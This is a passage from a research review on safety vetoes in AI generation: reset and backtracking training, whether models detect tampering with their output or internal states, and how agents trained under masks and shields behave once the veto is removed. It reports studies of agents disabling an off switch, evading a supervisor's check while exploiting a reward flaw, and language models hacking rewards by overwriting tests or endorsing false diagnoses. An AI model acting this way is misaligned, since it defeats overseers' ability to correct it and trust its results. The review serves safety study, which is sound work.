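Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers gave the model the unsafe beginning of an answer and trained it to imitate a RESET followed by a safe answer. They left the unsafe beginning out of the imitation target to avoid making it more likely. The second stage used direct preference optimization to favour resetting over completing an unsafe answer and to discourage resetting a safe one. Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of its answers to the safety test prompts after the first stage, and in 49.9% after the second.

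On 1,033 prompts, 1.5% of answers from the Llama model trained with resets were unsafe, compared with 5.2% from one trained on the same data without them. For Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without. Many of the resets were unnecessary, and on these prompts they delayed the first visible word by about a second. The researchers could make RESET less likely by lowering its logit, but the largest reduction they tried doubled the model's unsafe rate.

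Restarting a long, useful answer because of one offensive sentence is wasteful. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct only the harmful passage. The model produces a token that signals a correction, repeats the passage word for word, and then writes a replacement. Each safety policy can have its own token, so a developer can adjust one kind of correction without affecting the others.

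*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the method without the repetition. The model states the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove, and the software deletes them from the user's view. The model's cached states stay as they are, so the deleted passage can still influence the rest of the answer. The new method also fixed a problem with the 2025 training data. In comparisons judged by another AI model, a model trained on the old data beat an ordinary chat model only 28.2% of the time, while one trained on the new data won 49.4% of the time.

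| Method | What the model writes after a violation | What the user gets | Unsafe answers or continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESET (2024) | RESET, then a new answer | Only the new answer | 5.2% to 1.5% (Llama), 10.8% to 6.1% (Gemma) |
| BSAFE (2025) | The harmful passage again, then a replacement | The answer with the passage replaced | 52–69% to 6–9% |
| Backtracking by a number of tokens (2026) | A deletion command, then the rest of the answer | The answer without the deleted passage | 24–28% to 1–2% |

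The rates come from different tests, so they do not show which method is best. The BSAFE test used 100 answers prefilled with the start of a harmful passage, which explains the high starting rates.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues also tested what happened when the 2026 model could not backtrack. In one comparison, an ordinary chat model gave harmful answers to 24% of harmful requests and the backtracking model to 1%. With the backtracking tokens blocked, the backtracking model's rate rose to 18%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore depended on the model's ability to delete what it had written, and its underlying tendency to write harmful answers had fallen much less.

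The reward scheme may help explain this. Answers with no violations and answers that the model successfully repaired both earned +1. Unnecessary deletions earned −0.5, failed repairs −0.2, and violations left in place −1. The training therefore put little direct pressure on the model to avoid writing a harmful passage that it could reliably delete.

### Rejected text that stays visible, and text that is gone

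When a system erases rejected text completely, the model has no record of the failure. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes such a method. Every 32 tokens, the software prompts the model to classify the text so far as harmful or harmless and compares the probabilities of the two answers. If "harmful" is more likely, the software returns to the last safe point and either samples again or gives a safe fallback answer. It also removes the classification prompt from the text.

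Without any change to the weights, this reduced the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 89.7% to 5.6% for its base version. The models could recognize harmful text that they were still prone to writing, so the system has to keep checking after each deletion.

Diffusion language models, which fill in many masked positions over repeated steps, allow another form of erasure. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a system that masks flagged tokens again so they cannot influence later steps, then refills those positions while steering the model's internal states towards safer text.

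Leaving rejected text in view gives the model more information, but can also lead it to repeat the mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models reasoning problems together with incorrect draft solutions, mostly written by other models. The researchers told the models to check each draft first, but accuracy still typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. With one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B's score on a set of competition problems dropped from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's score on the same problems barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%.

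Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, new attempts still resembled the rejected draft more closely than attempts made without it did. GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a majority vote among independent attempts improved its accuracy. Training it to start over after finding an error raised its score on the competition problems from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below its score with no draft.

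These were errors in reasoning, and harmful text may behave differently. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that their models almost always wrote safe text after a RESET, even with the rejected text still in context, and they suggest that keeping it there can help. Their models were trained specifically in how to continue after a RESET, which the models in the reasoning tests mostly were not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, apply the same idea to reasoning models, rewarding them for reaching a safe answer from the unsafe beginnings of their own earlier reasoning.

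## Can a model notice that its output was changed as it wrote?

Language models usually react to changes in their own output, but they seldom mention the change and almost never identify its cause. Experiments measure whether a change shifts the model's next-token probabilities, whether the model remarks on it unprompted, and whether the model answers correctly when asked about it. Any one of these may occur without the others. Most of the evidence comes from text that researchers inserted, whereas a veto usually leaves words that the model itself produced.

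### More certainty on its own text

A prediction's entropy measures how uncertain it is. With p as the probability of each possible next token, it is

H = −Σ p ln p, over all tokens

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely. Nats are the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to 20 questions, some written by that model and some by four others, and measured its entropy at each token. Entropy was lowest on the model's own answers whether the text appeared as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn or with no chat formatting, but the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. The base version, which had no training as an assistant, showed almost no gap.

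To check whether Llama simply writes more predictable text than the other models, the researchers had five models process one another's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The researchers put the overall difference between a model's own text and other text at a factor of three to four, but the gap was near zero at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

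G. and Lindsey also compared versions of OLMo-3 32B saved at successive stages of training. The base model's entropy was no lower on its own text. After fine-tuning on example answers, it was lower, but only in the assistant's turn. Direct preference optimization extended the effect to the other two formats, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap. The effect therefore appeared before the model had any training on its own samples.

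The researchers call this implicit recognition, but it does not require the model to represent who wrote the text. Text sampled from a model tends to be text the model finds probable, and probable text could make the model's later predictions more certain.

### How one surprising token affects the next prediction

A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. When software samples directly from the model's probabilities, the average surprisal equals the entropy. A token is more surprising than expected only if its surprisal is higher than the entropy of the prediction it came from.

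To measure the effect of a single token, G. and Lindsey kept a context fixed, appended one token from a chosen rank in the model's own distribution, and recorded the entropy of the next prediction. They repeated this for 20 ranks, from the most probable token downwards. The results approximately followed a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Here S is the surprisal of the appended token, H is the entropy before it and H′ is the entropy after it. The slope a was similar for the base model, the chat model on web text and the chat model in a conversation. The constant β was near zero in the first two cases and strongly negative in the conversation. So in a conversation, entropy falls even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected, but rises after an unusually surprising one.

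The model's internal states represent how surprising the latest token was. Entropy rose when the researchers shifted these states towards high surprise and fell when they shifted them towards low surprise. A representation of entropy itself had almost no such influence, so the representation of surprise appears to be part of the mechanism and not just a by-product.

### Asking whether someone wrote the opening

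A chat model often settles on a topic before it writes anything. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct concentrates on far fewer foods than its base version. G. and Lindsey used this to test whether the model could report a prefill. They might start its answer with "Haggis is", tell it there was a 50% chance of a prefill, and ask after it had finished answering whether there had been one.

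They then altered the cached states of the user's prompt. In one version of the experiment:

1. The model answered the open question about food with no prefill, and correctly reported that there was none.
2. The researchers replaced the cached states of that question with states from a prompt asking specifically about haggis.
3. The model now reported a prefill, although its answer had not changed.

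This produced a false report in all eight subject areas they tried, though the timing of the replacement mattered in some. The reverse replacement made correct reports much less likely. In five areas where the model reliably detected real prefills, its probability of reporting one was between 0.56 and 0.99. Replacing the open prompt's states with those of the matching specific prompt lowered that probability to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

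The replacement worked even when it came after the whole answer, just before the model began its analysis. This suggests the model compares the topic stored with the prompt to the topic of the answer only when it needs to give a verdict. The entropy effect instead arises as each token enters the context, and depends on how well the model had predicted that token.

G. and Lindsey checked this by splitting the effect of the replacement into two parts. Adding only the part along the model's representations of entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reversed it as fully as the whole replacement had. A model can therefore become less certain after an inserted word without being able to report the insertion, and its report can change while the text stays the same.

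The model's stated reasons are also unreliable evidence of how it reached a verdict. In one sample answer about a colour, it justified a verdict of "prefilled" by calling a phrase more poetic than its usual tone. Style cannot explain the reversals, because every word of the answer stayed the same. The experiment covered only one model and a few short prompts, so other models may rely more on style.

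### Making a model accept a word it had disowned

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found a similar dependence on stored states in Claude models. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

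Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern of internal activity associated with bread while the model processed the original sentence. The model became more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the bread pattern later, during the question about the forced answer.

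This last result is consistent with the haggis experiment. Even a late change reversed the verdict there, but it altered the stored states of the earlier prompt, while Lindsey's late change altered only the follow-up question. In both experiments, the model seems to check an answer against what it had stored before the answer began.

Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. In a separate test, Lindsey asked models whether they detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and none of the standard Claude models falsely reported one in 100 trials without an injection. The two tests worked best at different depths in the network, which suggests they depend on different mechanisms.

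### Replacing a word while the model writes

In the prefill tests, the model is asked about the tampering. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) instead examines what models do when nobody mentions it. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, and the model continued from the altered text. Each of 19 open-weight models answered 100 factual questions with each of 101 replacement words, making 10,100 trials per model.

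Cetoli measured surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement and compared it with the average for an unaltered answer to the same question. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token. Three of the 19 models judged the written reactions by majority vote.

| Model | Rise in surprisal, nats | Remarked on an odd word | Stated that a word had been switched |
|---|---|---|---|
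| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 0.0% |

A large change in the probabilities did not make a model more likely to comment. Between 62% and 97% of answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Across all models, fewer than 0.1% of answers stated that a word had been switched.

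When the models did comment, they usually treated the text as their own or the user's, and seldom suggested that anyone had interfered. When the word "scarf" kept appearing in its answer, Gemma 3 27B said it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing "rowboat" and said it had meant to write something else. Qwen2.5-14B attributed "doormat" in its own answer to a typing mistake by the user.

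Models have difficulty explaining the problem clearly in this test, because the software also replaces "the" in any comment about the replacement. One model tried to describe the switch and ended up writing that "lantern" had replaced "lantern". The rise in surprisal is also hard to interpret, since an unrelated noun would make the rest of a sentence harder to predict no matter who put it there. The benchmark included no frontier models.

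### Larger models and altered answers

Frontier models do better when asked. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, first found everyday choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games, on which each model had a stable preference. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. When asked afterwards whether it had written all the text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged unaltered text.

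These figures come from a deliberately cautious test in which the model answered without reasoning. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models in advance also improved detection but caused more false alarms.

A model could also return to its own preference without reporting the insertion. Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of trials when the researchers altered an earlier turn, and in 4% it detected the text but went along with it. When they altered the start of an answer, it returned to its preference without detecting the text in 12% of trials, and detected the text but went along with it in 28%. Across the models tested, detection and resistance had almost no correlation.

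One test replaced some of the assistant turns in ordinary conversations. When asked, Opus 4.6 ranked a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. When models were asked only to continue, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever commented on the replaced turns, and they did so very rarely.

Some apparent detection came from clues unrelated to authorship. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to another model's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. Some models were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded, though Opus 4.6 disowned even most of its own successful work. Style also affected detection. Claude models were much more likely to flag inserted reasoning after a different model had rewritten it, and less likely to detect insertions that imitated the tested model's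 own answers.

### Altered reasoning

The evidence that models notice changes to their reasoning is weaker. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They told each model that someone might have changed its chain of thought, and changed it in half of the trials. Accuracy was generally slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Even when they deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two sets of science and general-knowledge questions were not significantly better than chance.

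The models were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than changes to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were noticing general oddities rather than departures from their own way of reasoning. When told that something had been changed and asked to find it, the models found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5–89.5% of trials on the general-knowledge questions. They found a deleted or reworded step in only a few percent of trials. In a separate test, accuracy fell below chance when the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step.

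Kimi found one deletion because its reasoning had examined every answer option in order except H. A veto would often leave no such gap. Napa and colleagues removed a step and kept the text after it, whereas a system that backtracks after a veto has the model write a new continuation from that point.

When the models weren't warned, they did not comment on the changes. Napa and colleagues describe an earlier informal study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) in which models also rarely flagged edits to their reasoning. Those models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

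A model can also react to inserted text without checking it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that models' stated confidence did not reflect errors in their own reasoning, although inserted expressions of doubt could make them correct those errors. The same expressions also made models abandon correct reasoning, and their scores fell substantially.

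### Does the intervention make models answer yes?

A model that always claims to detect tampering would be right in every altered trial. Tests on unaltered text reveal this problem, but they don't reveal whether the intervention itself makes the model more inclined to say yes.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model whether it detected them. At one setting, it appeared to be 97.3% accurate after they adjusted for its usual preference for "no". The injection had raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19. But the same injection raised it by 3.22 on questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the apparent detection was just a general shift towards "yes".

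Hahami and colleagues tested injected internal states, not altered text. Without an injection, their model strongly preferred no, so the finding does not show that models usually favour yes. The model also showed some real sensitivity to injections when a general preference for yes could not help. It identified which of ten sentences had received the injection up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

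Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports further evidence against a simple shift towards answering yes. In Gemma 3 27B, pushing the internal states in either of two opposite directions could trigger detection, which would not happen if detection depended on a single direction that favoured yes. An equivalent check for altered text would be to insert the same foreign passage and then ask an unrelated question whose answer is no.

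Training can also make models deny changes that they have registered. Removing the internal direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal states contained clear signs of one. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has registered no change.

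The kind of training matters too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, OLMo-3.1-32B could not distinguish injections from ordinary trials after fine-tuning on example answers, but it could after direct preference optimization. In the closely related OLMo-3 32B, the entropy effect was already present after that fine-tuning, at least in the assistant's turn. This is another sign that the implicit reaction and the ability to report depend on different things.

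### A vetoed token leaves less to notice

Most of these experiments put foreign text into the model's output or foreign activity into its internal states. Some vetoes also introduce foreign text. With Anthropic's streaming fallback, for example, the original model may later receive an answer that another model finished. But masking or resampling leaves only tokens drawn from the model's own distribution, so they are in its own style, and nobody chose them to conflict with its plans.

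If the software erases everything it rejects, the model can't detect a veto directly. It can only judge whether the remaining text is improbable enough to suggest one.

With token masking, the minimum size of this clue depends on how much probability the mask blocks. If the mask blocks a share m, it divides each allowed token's probability by 1 − m, as *(G)I-DLE* (2025) sets out. Each allowed token's original probability was at most 1 − m, so its original surprisal was at least −ln(1 − m).

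| Probability blocked | Lowest surprisal of the surviving token | Increase in its probability under the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 nats | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 2.3 nats | 10 times |
| 0.98 | 3.9 nats | 50 times |

Suppose the blocked token had a probability of 0.98 and the only alternative had 0.02. The entropy, which is the expected surprisal, was 0.10 nats, so the alternative's surprisal of 3.9 nats is far higher than expected. If the blocked token had a probability of 0.3 and the alternative had 0.7, the entropy was 0.61 nats and the alternative's surprisal was only 0.36. The alternative is then less surprising than an average draw, so its surprisal gives the model almost no sign that a token was blocked.

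G. and Lindsey's single-token test is the closest experimental match because the tokens they appended came from the model's own distribution. Their fitted line suggests that the model would become less certain after the veto in the first case but not in the second. Applying their result to vetoes is an inference, though, because they didn't tell the model that software might block tokens or ask whether any had been blocked.

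Even a very surprising token is weak evidence of a veto when vetoes are rare. In the 0.98 case, ordinary sampling would produce the alternative one time in 50. If a filter intervenes at one in 1,000 such positions, a model given all these figures should assign only about a 5% chance to a veto after the alternative appears. Lowering the temperature would strengthen the evidence. At half the usual temperature, ordinary sampling would produce the alternative about once in 2,400 draws, and the chance of a veto would rise to about 71%.

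*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes coherent reasoning interrupted by a random Tibetan token, although the model's most probable next token would have continued the text normally. Each unlikely token had a tiny probability, but there were so many of them that sampling occasionally picked one.

Rejecting whole answers can leave even less evidence. A strict filter that rejects 10% of answers makes each accepted answer 1.11 times as likely as before, so a single answer provides almost no evidence of the filter. A filter that rejects 98% makes each accepted answer 50 times as likely, as in the 0.98 example, but the evidence may be spread over hundreds of tokens, with no single surprising word.

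A model might more easily notice a veto that blocks something it had clearly planned. If a model plans to write about haggis and the filter rejects every mention of it, the cached states of the prompt may still represent haggis while the answer describes pizza. This mismatch resembles the one that made Llama report a prefill, so a model might also report interference if asked about it.

None of these studies tests this directly. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used a suitable method for another purpose. Two models played Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using any on a forbidden list. In one condition, whenever a model completed a forbidden word, the software went back, blocked that word's first token at that position, and let the model continue. Without any restriction, only 34% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules, so the software probably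 intervened often. The researchers measured how well the descriptions followed the rules and how easily the described words could be guessed, but did not ask the models whether they had noticed the interventions.

A direct test could switch such a mask on in half the trials and ask the model afterwards whether it had been active. With one masked position and ordinary sampling in the other half, the best score any detector could achieve is (1 + m)/2, where m is the probability of the blocked token. This is 99% when m is 0.98 and 65% when m is 0.3. A model that scored close to 65% in the second case would be using nearly all the evidence available.

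## What does a model learn when it is trained with the veto in force?

Training under a veto may teach the model almost nothing about the output that the veto blocks. Reinforcement learning works from the consequences of a model's actions, so if a filter stops an action before it has any consequences, the training has no evidence that the action was bad. The model can become very good at its task with the filter running and still attempt the blocked action as soon as someone removes the filter. Developers can add a penalty for each blocked attempt, which discourages the attempt but also rewards anything else that avoids triggering the filter.

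Most experiments that removed a veto after training used game-playing agents. These agents choose from a list of moves much as a language model chooses from a list of tokens, so the same mathematics applies, although the effects may differ in size.

### Masked and unmasked gradients

The simplest form of reinforcement learning samples an action, observes the reward, and changes the logits in proportion to the reward times the gradient of the action's log probability. With a softmax, this gradient is 1 − p for the chosen action's logit and −p for each of the other logits, where p is the probability of that logit's action. A positive reward therefore raises the logit of the chosen action and lowers all the others.

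Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions. Each has a logit of 1.0 and so a probability of 0.25. The agent chooses the first action and receives a reward of +1. Without a mask, the gradient is

[0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]

Now suppose the rules forbid the third action. The mask replaces its logit with a huge negative constant, such as −100,000,000, and the other three actions each have a probability of one third. If the agent again chooses the first action, the gradient is

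[0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]

The mask overwrites the forbidden action's logit with a constant, so changing the original logit doesn't affect the masked probabilities, and the gradient for that logit is exactly zero.

A developer could also use the mask to choose the action but compute the gradient from the unmasked probabilities, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. This gives the first vector, which lowers the logits of all the actions the agent did not choose, including the forbidden one. The table shows the agent's probabilities with the mask off, after one update of size 1.

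| Action | Before the update | After a masked gradient | After an unmasked gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 25% | 44.5% | 47.5% |
| Each of the two other permitted actions | 25% | 16.4% | 17.5% |
| Forbidden | 25% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

With the masked gradient, the forbidden action becomes slightly less probable only because the chosen action's logit rises. The forbidden action is now more probable than either of the permitted actions the agent didn't choose.

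Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is the correct policy gradient for the agent and mask combined, so this is not a training error. The update improves the reward they earn together, which the forbidden action's logit does not affect.

The unmasked gradient does not reliably discourage a forbidden action either. It lowers the action's logit in this example because the reward is positive. With a reward of −1, the gradient would reverse and raise that logit. Many algorithms subtract the average reward before each update, so that only better-than-average results count as positive. The changes to the forbidden action's logit then cancel out over many samples from the same position.

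The example also treats each logit as independent of the others. In a neural network, the logits depend on shared weights, so updates for other actions or situations can raise or lower a forbidden action's logit.

### Removing the mask after training

Huang and Ontañón tested the effect in a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources. The agent earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for returning it to base, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. At each step the agent selects a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Most squares hold no unit, so the mask limits the agent to valid choices. The researchers trained agents with masked gradients and then ran them without the mask, averaging the results over four training runs.

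| Map size | Return with the mask | Return without the mask | Selections of an invalid unit per episode, without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the 16 × 16 map, the agent made an invalid selection in about 83% of its steps. Random selection would do much worse, failing more than 99% of the time, because usually only two of the 256 squares hold a unit that the agent can use. Training had raised the logits of the useful squares but had not directly lowered the others.

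The researchers trained other agents with a penalty for invalid actions instead of a mask. On the 16 × 16 map, agents with penalties of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point almost never selected an invalid unit, but their average return was at most 1. They seldom found the first reward, so they did not learn the task.

Naive masking also reached a return of 40 on the 16 × 16 map, although the agent's probabilities changed far more abruptly between updates. Huang and Ontañón removed the mask only from agents trained on masked gradients, so it remains unknown whether agents trained with naive masking would have selected fewer invalid actions once the mask was removed.

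### Removing a safety shield

A shield enforces a safety rule, much as a mask in a strategy game enforces the rules of the game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield as a program built from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Alshiekh and colleagues intended the shield to stay on during training and use, so the agent did not need to learn the rule.

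In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) switched the shield off to test what their agents had learned. The agents played a two-player version of Snake, in which the shield blocks moves that risk a collision. They used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action (its Q-value) and generally picks the action with the highest estimate. An agent normally learns that a move is dangerous by crashing and losing 100 points. If the shield prevents every crash, the agent never gets the evidence that would lower its estimate for that move.

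The researchers therefore also tried informed shields, which subtract 100 points from the agent's reward for each blocked action. One blocked any move with more than a 1% risk, while the other was much more permissive. The table gives results across 1,000 games per condition for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks.

| Training | Wins with the shield off | Wins with the shield on |
|---|---|---|
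| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield without feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The four agents performed almost equally well with the shield on, but with it off, the agent trained without a shield won 172 more games than the one trained with a shield but no feedback about blocked moves. The shielded agents had also earned more reward during training, so a developer who looked only at the training results would have thought they were better.

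Penalties helped, but recovered less than half of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were harder to learn from because they applied to moves that might lead to a crash later, whereas the unshielded agent lost points for the crash itself. In a second experiment with a more cautious agent, the strict informed shield clearly reduced collisions, but the permissive one did not. The agent trained without a shield was again the safest when no shield was running.

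### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A veto can also replace the agent's action with another, as when a human operator stops a robot. An agent might then learn to avoid the interruption instead of the behaviour that caused it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

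Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the bias with a small decision problem. An agent can earn 0.9 points at every step by staying where it is, or 1 point at every step by following a route through a second location. Each future step counts half as much as the one before it, so staying is worth 1.8 in total and the route is worth 2. If an operator interrupts the agent at the second location at least half the time, forcing it to take an action worth nothing, the route is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore stay where it is, and the operator will never interrupt it.

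Whether this happens depends on how the agent updates its estimates. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the estimate for an action towards these targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest Q-value available in the next state

Sarsa: reward + γ × the Q-value of the action actually taken in the next state

γ is the discount on future rewards, set to 0.5 in the example. If an operator forces the next action, Sarsa updates its estimates using the value of that action, so the interruption lowers its estimates for the actions that led to it. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, whether or not the operator allowed it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that it eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it becomes so if its update uses an action drawn from its own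 policy instead of the forced one.

A "safely" interruptible agent does not learn to resist or seek interruptions, but it also does not learn to avoid whatever prompted them. If an operator keeps stopping a harmful action that the reward function scores highly, the agent will still prefer that action when the interruptions end, because it is designed so that interruptions do not change its preferences.

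The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions must therefore be random, and their probability can approach 1 only slowly. A mask or shield that blocks an action every time breaks this condition. The proof would not apply to the Snake agents, although they used a form of Q-learning, because they could never find out what the blocked moves led to.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to masks and other changes to an agent's actions. One test used a grid world where a supervisor may stop the agent from reaching its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch.

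| Learning method | How it treats changes to its actions | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | No |
| Sarsa, using its own intended next action | Ignores them | No |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | Accounts for future changes but not for the current one | Yes |
| Evolution strategies, which search for whatever policy earns the most reward | Accounts for all of them | Yes |

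Langlois and Everitt show that how a method responds to interruptions depends on whether its learning objective includes the changes to the agent's actions. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the method was on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. But one on-policy version of Sarsa ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does.

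Ignoring changes to actions also has drawbacks. In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made its later actions partly random. Agents trained with the two methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because those methods also ignored its effect on the agents' actions. In a third test, a supervisor blocked agents that it expected to exploit a flaw in the reward. The Q-learning agent kept trying to exploit the flaw and being stopped, while the evolution strategy found a policy that passed the check and still exploited the flaw. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behaviour may be preferable despite its lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

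Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's analysis suggests that these methods respond to a veto, because they optimize the reward earned with the veto in place. Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses methods of this kind.

In the earlier example of answers beginning with A or B, the mask allowed both openings but forced an improbable ending after A. If those forced endings receive low rewards, training will make the model less likely to start with A. But if the update uses masked probabilities, the forbidden endings after A still get no gradient of their own. The model would learn to avoid situations in which the mask produces poor text, but could still prefer the forbidden endings when it is in one.

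### Training a language model under a grammar

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) tries to teach language models to make better choices under a mask. The models write in fixed formats, and a grammar masks every token that would break the format.

For each input, the model generates four candidate answers with the mask on. Three are random samples, and the fourth comes from beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable complete one it finds. A frozen copy of the original model scores each candidate on how probable it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. The update then favours candidates that score better than the others in their group.

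The mask determines which candidates the model can write, but both the scores and the update use unmasked probabilities. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1% to two permitted tokens and the rest to forbidden ones. Masking raises the two probabilities to about 67% and 33%, which hides how low they were. Tuccio and colleagues keep the original values so that the scores reflect this.

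GrammarRL therefore uses the kind of gradient that can reach forbidden tokens, but the comparison within each group limits its effect. The four relative scores sum to zero. At the first token, where all the candidates share the same context, their direct pushes on a forbidden token's logit cancel exactly. Once the candidates diverge, forbidden tokens lose ground in the contexts of better-than-average candidates and gain it in those of worse-than-average ones. (This leaves aside a separate term that keeps the model close to its original version.)

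Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on translating English into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific abstracts, and listing the names in a text. GrammarRL improved scores by an average of 9.8 points out of 100 over the original models, which chose the most probable permitted token at each step. The largest gain was in translation, where the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 34.2 to 57.0.

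The grammar stayed on during testing, so every answer had a valid format before and after training. The scores show that the models learned to write better answers within the grammar, but not whether they became less likely to break it. Measuring that would require running the trained models without the mask.

### Screening and penalties

A classifier can also check complete answers during training, and the developer can then screen out or penalize the ones it flags.

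Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They built three training environments in which the model could earn reward by cheating:

- In coding, a flaw let the model overwrite the tests that were supposed to check its program.
- In medical chat, the model received partial reward for agreeing with a patient's incorrect diagnosis.
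- In writing biographies, the model could raise its total score by including more facts, even if many were false.

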